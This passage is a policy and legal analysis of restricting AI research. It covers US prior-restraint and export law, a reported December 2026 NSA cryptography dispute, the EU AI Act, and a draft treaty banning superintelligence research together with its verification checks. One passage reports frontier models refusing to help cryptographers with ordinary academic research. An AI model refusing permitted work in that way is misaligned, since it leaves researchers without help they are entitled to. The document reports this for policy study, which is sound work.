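| Ordinary classification | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | Officials and contractors with access | Disclosure to people without clearance | Only if the work used classified information or a secret contract |
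| Grant conditions | Acceptance of federal money | The recipient | Whatever the terms forbid, within constitutional limits | Yes, if the terms cover it |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, is the only one of these laws with a "born secret" rule, under which information is classified from the moment it exists until officials release it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens. But the Act's subject matter is narrow. It would cover a paper in which a language model worked out part of a warhead design, but not a method that speeds up every transformer, even if a weapons laboratory uses that method.

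Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office issues a secrecy order, which lasts up to a year and is renewable. George Davida was briefly under such an order in the 1970s. The Act does not cover researchers who publish without applying for a patent. US law also lets inventors apply up to a year after they publish, when an order would come too late to keep the invention secret.

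Export controls are broader. The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for some or all foreign destinations. Under its deemed-export rule, showing listed technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, for example in a laboratory meeting, counts as exporting it to that person's country.

Two exemptions keep most university work outside these rules. Technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, for example on a website or at an open conference, are exempt as published. Results that researchers intend to publish are exempt as fundamental research, as long as the researchers have not agreed to secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. Encryption software is a partial exception, because people who publish some encryption code must notify the government.

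A university that agreed to keep a method confidential could lose the fundamental research exemption. If the method were on the list, the university might need a licence before discussing it with its own foreign doctoral students. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for letting a Chinese and an Iranian student work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project, in violation of the parallel law on military technology. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2011.

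In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend export controls to AI models themselves. Its rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted publicly available weights. Even this rule would not have restricted FlashAttention, DPO or AutoGPT. Four months later the department announced that it would not enforce it.

The government's power to restrict publication through grant conditions is limited. A 1985 presidential directive tells agencies to leave unclassified fundamental research unrestricted unless a statute provides otherwise, and to classify work that needs secrecy. A president could replace that directive, but a federal district court set a firmer limit in 1991. The National Institutes of Health had offered Stanford University a contract for artificial heart research, with a clause that let officials block publication of preliminary results.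 Stanford refused the clause and sued, and the court held that the clause violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

### Prior restraint

A government order that forbids speech before it happens is a prior restraint. US courts distrust such orders more than punishment afterwards, because nobody outside the case can judge speech that never appeared. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a newspaper. The Court suggested that a wartime government could still stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

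Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, and that phrase has become the usual test.

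The Pentagon Papers were classified, but that alone did not stop the newspapers from publishing them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a classification scheme for AI research would depend on enforcement in court, where the government would have to meet this test. Enforcement after a leak is also difficult. A trial may reveal more of the secret, so agencies often prefer to discipline the leaker quietly.

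Only one court has directly considered a "born secret". In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal district judge barred publication in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with large industrial resources could use it. But he thought it might save such a country time, and that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. He also noted that the Atomic Energy Act authorised this kind of order, while no statute had authorised one for the Pentagon Papers.

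The order lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from an amateur researcher who had worked out much of the same information. With the information now public, the government dropped its case, the appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional, and one district judge's decision does not bind other courts.

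### Source code in the courts

Papers are clearly speech, but programs are harder to classify because people read them and computers run them. The main cases date from the 1990s, when US export law treated strong encryption much like a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued, and a federal district court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved the rules to the Commerce Department, and the same court struck them down again in 1997.

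In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that some applications had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not appeal to a court. It stressed that it was not holding that all software is speech. The ruling did not become a lasting precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and the case ended in 2003 without a new ruling on the main question.

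Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but needed a licence to export the electronic version. A federal district court in Ohio ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code mainly performs a function rather than expressing ideas. In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that courts should consider what the code can do. It sent the case back to the district court because the export rules had changed.

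*Junger* remains binding in four states, though the Sixth Circuit did not say whether the licensing rules were valid. Later courts have often upheld limits on code because of what the code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. Mark and Scher list similar rulings on nuclear simulation software and on files for making guns at home.

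### FlashAttention as a test case

Mark and Scher think classifying dangerous AI research would be sound policy, so their doubts about its legality deserve some weight. They expect courts to treat training algorithms as protected speech, since people write, read and discuss them, but not model weights, since those are instructions to a machine. They compare weights with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the Ninth Circuit denied it protection. But the 1999 panel expressed no opinion on object code, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. The comparison may still be right, but it has less support than they suggest.

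If a law had let officials forbid the FlashAttention paper in May 2022, the government would almost certainly have lost a court challenge. It would have had to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It would have argued that the paper makes training cheaper, so someone with enough chips might train a stronger model, which someone might then misuse. Each step depends on a later choice by another person, and most readers would do nothing harmful. The paper contains equations, a proof and test results, and its authors worked at universities, where Mark and Scher think protection is strongest. Google had also already published a related method.

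The government would have a better chance of defending a ban in court if it covered only the code. Officials could argue that they were restricting what the program does and leaving people free to publish the ideas. If a court agreed, it would apply a milder test, under which a rule must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. But a ban on the code alone would mainly delay students and small firms, so it would be harder to defend as protection against catastrophe.

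Mark and Scher think *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) gives the government some help. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as resolving conflicts, because any support could free resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that an attack was near. However, the Court emphasised that the ban covered only help given in coordination with a listed group, not independent speech. *Holder* would therefore support a ban on privately teaching such a group to train models, but it gives much less support for a ban on a paper addressed to everyone.

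Licensing is easier to defend than an outright ban if the scheme has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. Mark and Scher expect such a scheme to work for releasing finished models, which officials can test. A reviewer would find it much harder to write clear standards for a general method such as DPO, which raised or lowered safety scores depending on the data.

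Any of these schemes would also need a new act of Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no agency with such authority over AI research. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence and has few provisions on withholding information. President Trump revoked the order in 2025 before any court had ruled on it.

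Even an agency with legal authority over publication would be slow to issue a rule. A significant rule normally needs a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps could take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. FlashAttention appeared less than six months after the Google method it improved on. Congress could shorten the process, and rules on military matters or emergencies can skip parts of it, but a rule that named individual methods would keep falling behind new research.

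US law therefore has the least power over university papers. It has more power over a company's model weights, private transfers to foreign customers, and research done under government contracts.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A dispute that became public in December 2026 is testing how far the government can control publication without a clear statute. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they found using unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software update to the same system cannot remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

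The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computation. This is consistent with the companies' own statement, since a mathematical weakness can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs and still leave it requiring a large amount.

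Private talks with the Trump administration had been under way since the summer. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-assisted cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic had reportedly held back since October, and Google's work had largely stopped in November. Oreskovic (*The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, 2026) cites the same Reuters report but attributes the October date to OpenAI. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three companies paused.

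On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. Four days later Reuters reported that the agency was considering three restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first.

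Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked companies to pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The evidence for the request and its terms therefore comes mainly from anonymous sources.

#### The uncertain legal basis

Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) says it is unclear what authority the NSA has to impose restrictions. None of the existing powers fits well. Weaknesses in encryption are not nuclear data, and the Invention Secrecy Act would apply only if a company sought a patent. Ordinary classification could cover work a company did for the government, or information it received from the government, but not a result its own staff found with its own model.

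Export law comes closest to a legal power over publication. The Commerce Department's export control list includes tools for breaking encryption, so the department might require a licence before a company shared an unpublished attack with a foreign employee. The NSA doesn't have this power, and the department would lose it once the company published the attack. Reuters reports that the government often requires clearances for secret work it pays for, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

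The NSA may not need a statute as long as the companies cooperate, and they have reasons to keep the government's goodwill. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company to suppress someone else's speech but may not coerce it into doing so. A request is hard to distinguish from a threat when the same government can delay the company's next product.

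A formal ban on publication would also face Stewart's test. The companies have said that their findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", and anyone who challenged a ban would quote that sentence. The government could answer that publishing the full attack would turn a distant threat into an immediate one. Its argument would be much stronger than it would be against FlashAttention, because the government could show a judge the specific system at risk.

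#### The effect on academics

The restrictions already affect people who made no agreement with the NSA. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that frontier models are refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic research. In some cases, the same models would readily have helped a few weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic announced broad new limits on using its models for cryptography.

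These academics have lost a tool, but no one has forbidden them to publish. To bring a First Amendment claim against a private company that refuses to serve them, they would have to prove that the government forced it to refuse. OpenAI could have controlled AutoGPT in the same way, by cutting off access to the model. This kind of control avoids the law of prior restraint almost entirely, though researchers can still turn to open-weight models.

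Foreign researchers could lose more. One of Reuters' sources warned that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' work in a way that bars them from reading it. AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for Americans.

#### The arguments on both sides

Supporters of restriction worry most about theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. He described encryption as a special case, which suggests he would not accept the same rule for AI research in general.

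Defenders have acted even though the details remain secret. Reuters reports that the warning of 2 December led Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to speed up their moves to stronger encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the date for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Such a warning gives people time to protect themselves without telling attackers how the attack works.

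Opponents doubt that secrecy will last. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans could not, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that estimate holds for cryptography, a Chinese lab could find by January the weaknesses that Anthropic knew about in October, well before most of the internet has changed its encryption. A pause on further research might then leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that attackers had found.

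The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Castro (2026) describes two cases in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted messages while letting the government hold spare keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. The second involved a standard for generating random keys that the NSA had secretly influenced. The 2013 Snowden leaks strengthened earlier suspicions about the standard, and the US standards institute then withdrew it. Both cases are good reasons to let independent researchers test government claims, and to be wary of letting the NSA alone decide how long a weakness stays secret.

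Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks the proposals could be catastrophic for public cryptography research. He fears the NSA could gain the control over academic work that it has sought at various times for half a century. Under the voluntary review of the 1980s, authors kept their tools and made the final decision on publication. The reported proposals would remove both advantages for authors whose work depended on a frontier model.

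Anthropic and OpenAI hold a position between the two camps. They restrict the release of their findings and what their customers can do, but defend their own testing by arguing that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived repeated attacks. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Their position is coherent, but it is also convenient for them, because they own the strongest models and would continue research that their customers could not do.

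#### How a cryptographic weakness differs from an AI method

When a cryptographic weakness is found, experts can list the systems that rely on the broken mathematics, estimate the resources an attack would need and tell the owners what to install instead. Secrecy can end once people have replaced those systems, because the result is then mostly harmless. Some harm would remain, since the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, which they could read later.

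FlashAttention has no such target and no replacement that would make it safe. Almost everyone who trains a model benefits from it, including people who build defences. During a delay in publication, the public would have no particular task to finish, and nobody could say when the delay should end. A regulator could still hope to gain time for safety research in general, but would have to weigh that against the loss to every user.

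The December dispute also involves two kinds of secret, the weakness itself and the technique the companies used to get their models to find it. The technique is closer to ordinary capabilities research, because one that makes a model better at finding flaws in cryptography may also make it better at other mathematics. The case for keeping the weakness secret temporarily does not automatically apply to the technique. If the government treated both alike, a rule for cryptography could become a much wider control on AI research.

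### The European Union's research exemption

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems and models. It does not restrict papers as such, but it can affect what researchers release with them. Wernick and Meding argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2026) that an ordinary upload to a code repository may bring a university group under rules designed for companies.

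The Act exempts a system or model developed and put into service only for scientific research. Wernick and Meding read this as covering only use inside an institution or by a direct research partner. A separate exemption covers testing and development before a product reaches the market. Neither clearly covers a researcher who offers a model to the public, because under the Act, supplying a product on the EU market includes supplying it free of charge. The supply must still be part of a "commercial activity", and it is unclear what that means for a university.

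Where a paper is published may not matter much, because the EU AI Act applies to developers outside the EU if they offer a system on the European market. Major AI conferences encourage authors to release code and models, but ICML's ethics rules also require compliance with the Act, so an author who follows one conference policy may have trouble with another.

The duties depend on what the system does. Suppose a doctoral student publishes a model that ranks job applicants. The Act treats many employment systems as high-risk, so the student might have to manage risks throughout the system's life, document the data and guard against cyberattacks. A student who has since left the university would find this very hard. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for offering a prohibited system.

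These duties probably would not apply to FlashAttention, because code that speeds up a calculation is neither an AI system nor a trained model. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP of training as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model, and the FlashAttention paper's experiments together used less than a hundredth of that. The Act does not cover DPO's equations either, although it might cover a large model trained with DPO. AutoGPT might also be covered, because a program that combines a model with other components can count as an AI system. The Act exempts open-source systems, except for prohibited or high-risk uses.

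The Commission says that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. That leaves open whether publication ends the research stage. Wernick and Meding want lawmakers to settle this. Until they do, a cautious university might publish the paper but withhold the model, even if nobody thinks the model is dangerous.

### China's export list

China requires a government licence to export certain listed technologies. In August 2020 its ministries added technology for recommending content to individual users to the list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer. The regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation. They do not obviously cover a free paper or model that anyone can download. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its training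 method in January 2025, while these controls were in force.

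## Bans on the research itself and how they would be checked

US and EU law leave researchers free to look for better ways to train AI, even where those laws limit what people may release. A draft treaty from November 2025 would ban some of that research worldwide. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They want to halt ASI development until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the halt last.

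### Why limits on chips may not be enough

The draft first bans using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train older models further. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be impractical.

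Better methods would weaken these limits, as they would any limit on computation. To keep the same assurance, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips as fast as methods improved. The table shows how the 16-chip limit would fall under three of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years |
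|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 H100s | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 H100s | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 H100s | 0.2 | 0.02 |

At the threefold rate, the limit drops below a single chip in the third year. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

They also worry about sudden jumps, because inspectors might get little warning of another discovery like the transformer. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a factor of 352 at 2023 scale, which would make such a jump much more serious. A third worry is that an approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less computation, and then limits on chips would hardly matter.

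One reply is that limits on chips would slow research too, because researchers need chips to test ideas. Scher, writing alone in 2026, notes that no one has publicly established how far frontier research depends on computation. Barnett found that about half of 36 important methods needed no more than eight H100s, which suggests that much research would survive. Even if the chip rules alone cut yearly progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip within seven years. Chip limits might therefore be enough for a short halt, but probably not for one lasting decades.

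### What the draft forbids and permits

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- ways of training outside monitored facilities, or of getting around the computation limits
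- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

A Research Controls division within an international technical body would sort restricted research into two classes, "controlled" and "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and neither they nor anyone in their territory could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The wording is broad because several countries may share one project, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each country would need laws to carry this out. In the United States, the ban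 on teaching and publishing would face the same First Amendment objections as any other prior restraint.

A separate rule controls which methods people may use in larger training runs. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must hand over the training code and give the technical body supervised access to the data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Developers could not use a new method in such a run until the technical body added it to the list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, but the research ban still applies to them.

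The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This process would be much faster than the seven or eight months that US agencies may need for an ordinary rule, but it could also make a project illegal overnight.

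Article IX requires every country to have an agency that explains the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. The agency must also provide a secure way for people to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. Scher and colleagues treat the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons as a precedent, since a physicist who discovers a weapon design by accident faces a similar problem.

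The number of people the agencies would have to deal with depends on whom they decide to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency could know most of the first group personally, but many researchers outside those companies belong only to the larger groups.

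### FlashAttention, DPO and AutoGPT under the draft

Suppose the treaty had been in force when Dao and colleagues finished FlashAttention in May 2022. FlashAttention is a method for training general-purpose AI, so a regulator would have had to decide whether it "dramatically" reduces the computation needed. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, but it does reduce chip time. It trained GPT-2 small about 1.7 times as fast as the better of the two older programs, a gain equal to six months of ordinary progress at the threefold yearly rate. The regulator could reasonably call this dramatic, and a lawyer for the university could reasonably disagree.

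The regulator's second argument would be that efficient software also weakens the chip limit. The two-year figure for reaching 10²⁴ FLOP is based on chips running at half their top speed. At 70%, the same run would take about 17 months, though even perfect software could not cut it below one year.

The treaty's limits on computation would not have revealed the project. Barnett estimates that the FlashAttention experiments used hardware equivalent to fewer than three H100s, below the monitoring threshold of 16. All the experiments together used about a sixteenth of the operations that would require approval for a single run. The ban would therefore have depended on the authors, their universities and their funders recognising that the work was restricted. The US agencies that funded some of the work would themselves have been in breach if the division had classed it as prohibited.

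DPO fits the draft's language more easily, because the treaty defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include training algorithms and work done after pretraining. DPO also needs less computation than the reinforcement learning it replaced. The experiments would again have been too small to notice. The largest model in the paper has 6 billion parameters. Assuming 170,000 pairs of answers, 500 tokens per answer and the usual six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that requires approval.

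Rafailov and colleagues could not have relied on a general exemption for safety research, because Article VIII doesn't contain one. The technical body may make exceptions for safety evaluations, but those concern training runs. This creates a difficulty for the treaty's own purpose, because Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, and those researchers may need to develop new training methods to build it. The draft leaves the division to decide whether to class work like DPO as controlled, which would let researchers continue it under supervision.

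It is unclear whether the ban covers AutoGPT. The same definition excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting", and AutoGPT is one of these, but none of the later articles uses the defined phrase. Article VIII lists training methods, and AutoGPT trains nothing, but the list gives only examples. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say the ban should cover better algorithms for inference (running a finished model). They also warn that a new prompting method could make an old model much better, and want the technical body to watch for this.

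On the evidence from 2023, AutoGPT would probably have been legal, because it barely improved on GPT-4's own score on GAIA and so was hardly a material advance towards superintelligence. An agent program that tripled a model's score would be harder to judge. Training the next model on records of an agent's successful steps is a training method, so it would fall under the first item on the list.

### The checks Scher proposes

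Scher's 2026 study is about how governments could tell whether others were obeying a treaty that bans some AI research. It leaves open which research the treaty should ban. It covers three kinds of possible violator. The first is a government with a secret project and expert security. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which inspectors know about and which generally follows the law. The third is an academic or small group with few resources, perhaps acting out of conviction.

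Scher lists 28 measures in four groups.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Known high-risk organisations and researchers | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, review before publication |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, automatic screening of what people ask models to do |
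| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Security for existing algorithms and data, limits on models that can do AI research |

Five of the 28 are not checks in the usual sense. Teaching researchers the rules, for example, makes accidental violations less likely but doesn't reveal deliberate ones.

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering highest for detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, is a model for paying informants. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation.

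Scher prefers automatic checks for known organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and report only signs of restricted research, so inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. Similar systems could screen the work people give to AI models. Scher also values reviewing the training code run on monitored chips, because this could keep a forbidden method off the largest clusters even if someone had developed it elsewhere.

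Some of the other measures are already used in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work reliably as a screening tool.

Most of the second group would affect a university only if the authorities classed its researchers as high-risk. Those researchers might have to register their plans and submit papers for review before publication. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, and acknowledges that people struggle to predict what a line of research will lead to. For researchers outside that class, the simplest check is to read what they publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects open scientific papers when it looks for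 undeclared nuclear work. This check suits people who publish freely, but it can't keep a forbidden method secret, because inspectors would find the method only after it was public.

### How much a ban would slow research

Scher expects the law itself to deter much of the research, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though this is speculative and depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

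We can estimate what that could mean for the chip limit with a simple calculation, by assuming that methods improve threefold a year without a ban and that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to effort.

| Effort that remains | Yearly improvement in methods | Time until the 16-chip limit must fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 1.12-fold | 25 years |
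| 1% | 1.01-fold | About 250 years |

If the assumption held, even the weaker result would protect the chip limit for decades. But the assumption probably makes a ban look too effective, because researchers often duplicate one another's work, and losing nine-tenths of them may reduce progress by much less than nine-tenths. The people most willing to break the law may also be unusually good or unusually bad researchers, and nobody knows which.

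Scher's main doubt is about secret data centres, which could run both experiments and AI systems that do research. Some of the measures also need years of technical work before anyone could use them. Scher sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism, and is unsure how well governments could verify a ban.

### Surveillance, unclear rules and AI researchers

The checks would give governments considerable power over scientists. Under the draft, officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

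Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, since superintelligence might give enormous power to between one and ten people. They add that governments already carry out extensive surveillance and inspect nuclear facilities, and that narrow powers, international control and openness would limit abuse. Whether this justifies placing inspectors in a few hundred laboratories depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is. To someone who considers it remote, inspections would mean a certain loss of freedom for an uncertain benefit. The reply is also less reassuring in a country whose courts cannot restrain its security services.

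Governments could reduce the burden on scientists by paying them to do other work. In 1994, the United States and other countries set up a centre to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful employment. Scher and colleagues suggest using similar incentives alongside penalties. Such payments could help a doctoral student whose subject had just become illegal, but the total cost would grow quickly if the ban extended far beyond the leading labs.

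The draft's boundaries are also hard to apply. "Materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" each require a judgement about the future, and the ruling on a paper like FlashAttention can depend on whether the regulator counts operations or hours. Scher and colleagues would let researchers ask the division for a ruling in advance, and would let the division adjust the rules as the field changed. Advance rulings would help careful researchers if they came quickly, but frequent rule changes would make multi-year projects harder to plan. Scher's study leaves the definition of banned research to others, so it cannot show how well the checks would work if that definition were vague.

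The permission for applied research has a similar weakness, because permitted work can produce a general advance. A hospital group might improve how its model handles long medical records and find that the method works for every kind of text. Article IX would give the group somewhere to report the result, but not necessarily the right to publish it.

AI systems that do research pose a more basic problem. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips once AI could replace the experts. Inspectors would then learn much less from interviews and employment records. Copies of a model are also harder to find than people. In the earlier calculation, if research effort fell to 10% of its original level, AI that made the remaining researchers ten times as productive would cancel out the fall.

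This change may be close. Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said in summer 2026 that several American companies were about to automate the whole process of AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft mainly to control training, but warned that a later halt would also have to control how people use existing models. Automatic screening on monitored chips could do part of this. Scher notes that it would also raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching researchers. The models' users might still object to having their work read.

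Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They propose starting with joint declarations and information exchanges between the United States and China, and negotiating research restrictions only later.

### Proposals that cover only the large labs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours much narrower rules. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

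Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says the principles are meant for frontier companies. The law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic.

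An earlier Anthropic framework suggests which developers a law might cover. The Decoder reports that it would apply only to those that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also meet a size test, for example by earning over $500 million from AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block the release of dangerous models, but warns against overly broad powers. The FlashAttention experiments used about 1/16,000 of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a law based on the framework, the developers of FlashAttention, DPO and AutoGPT would have had no new duties, though a large lab that used their work would have had to test the resulting model.

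The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 is less specific. Willison reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for preparations, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague.

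Nothing in that request refers to a university group with eight chips, but the tools could affect one later, since a program that recognises new training methods would work on any monitored cluster, including a university's. Hammond's version would apply only to the companies. He suggests an industry group with a limited exemption from competition law, which could agree on delays and pay for outside testing. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if no one works out a better one first.

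Whether such proposals can leave outside research alone depends largely on how long the slowdown has to last. At the threefold rate, methods improve by a factor of about 1.3 during a 90-day wait, even if every researcher keeps working. Over ten years, the factor would be about 59,000. Free publication would therefore undermine a ten-year halt much more than a law that spaces out new models by a few months.

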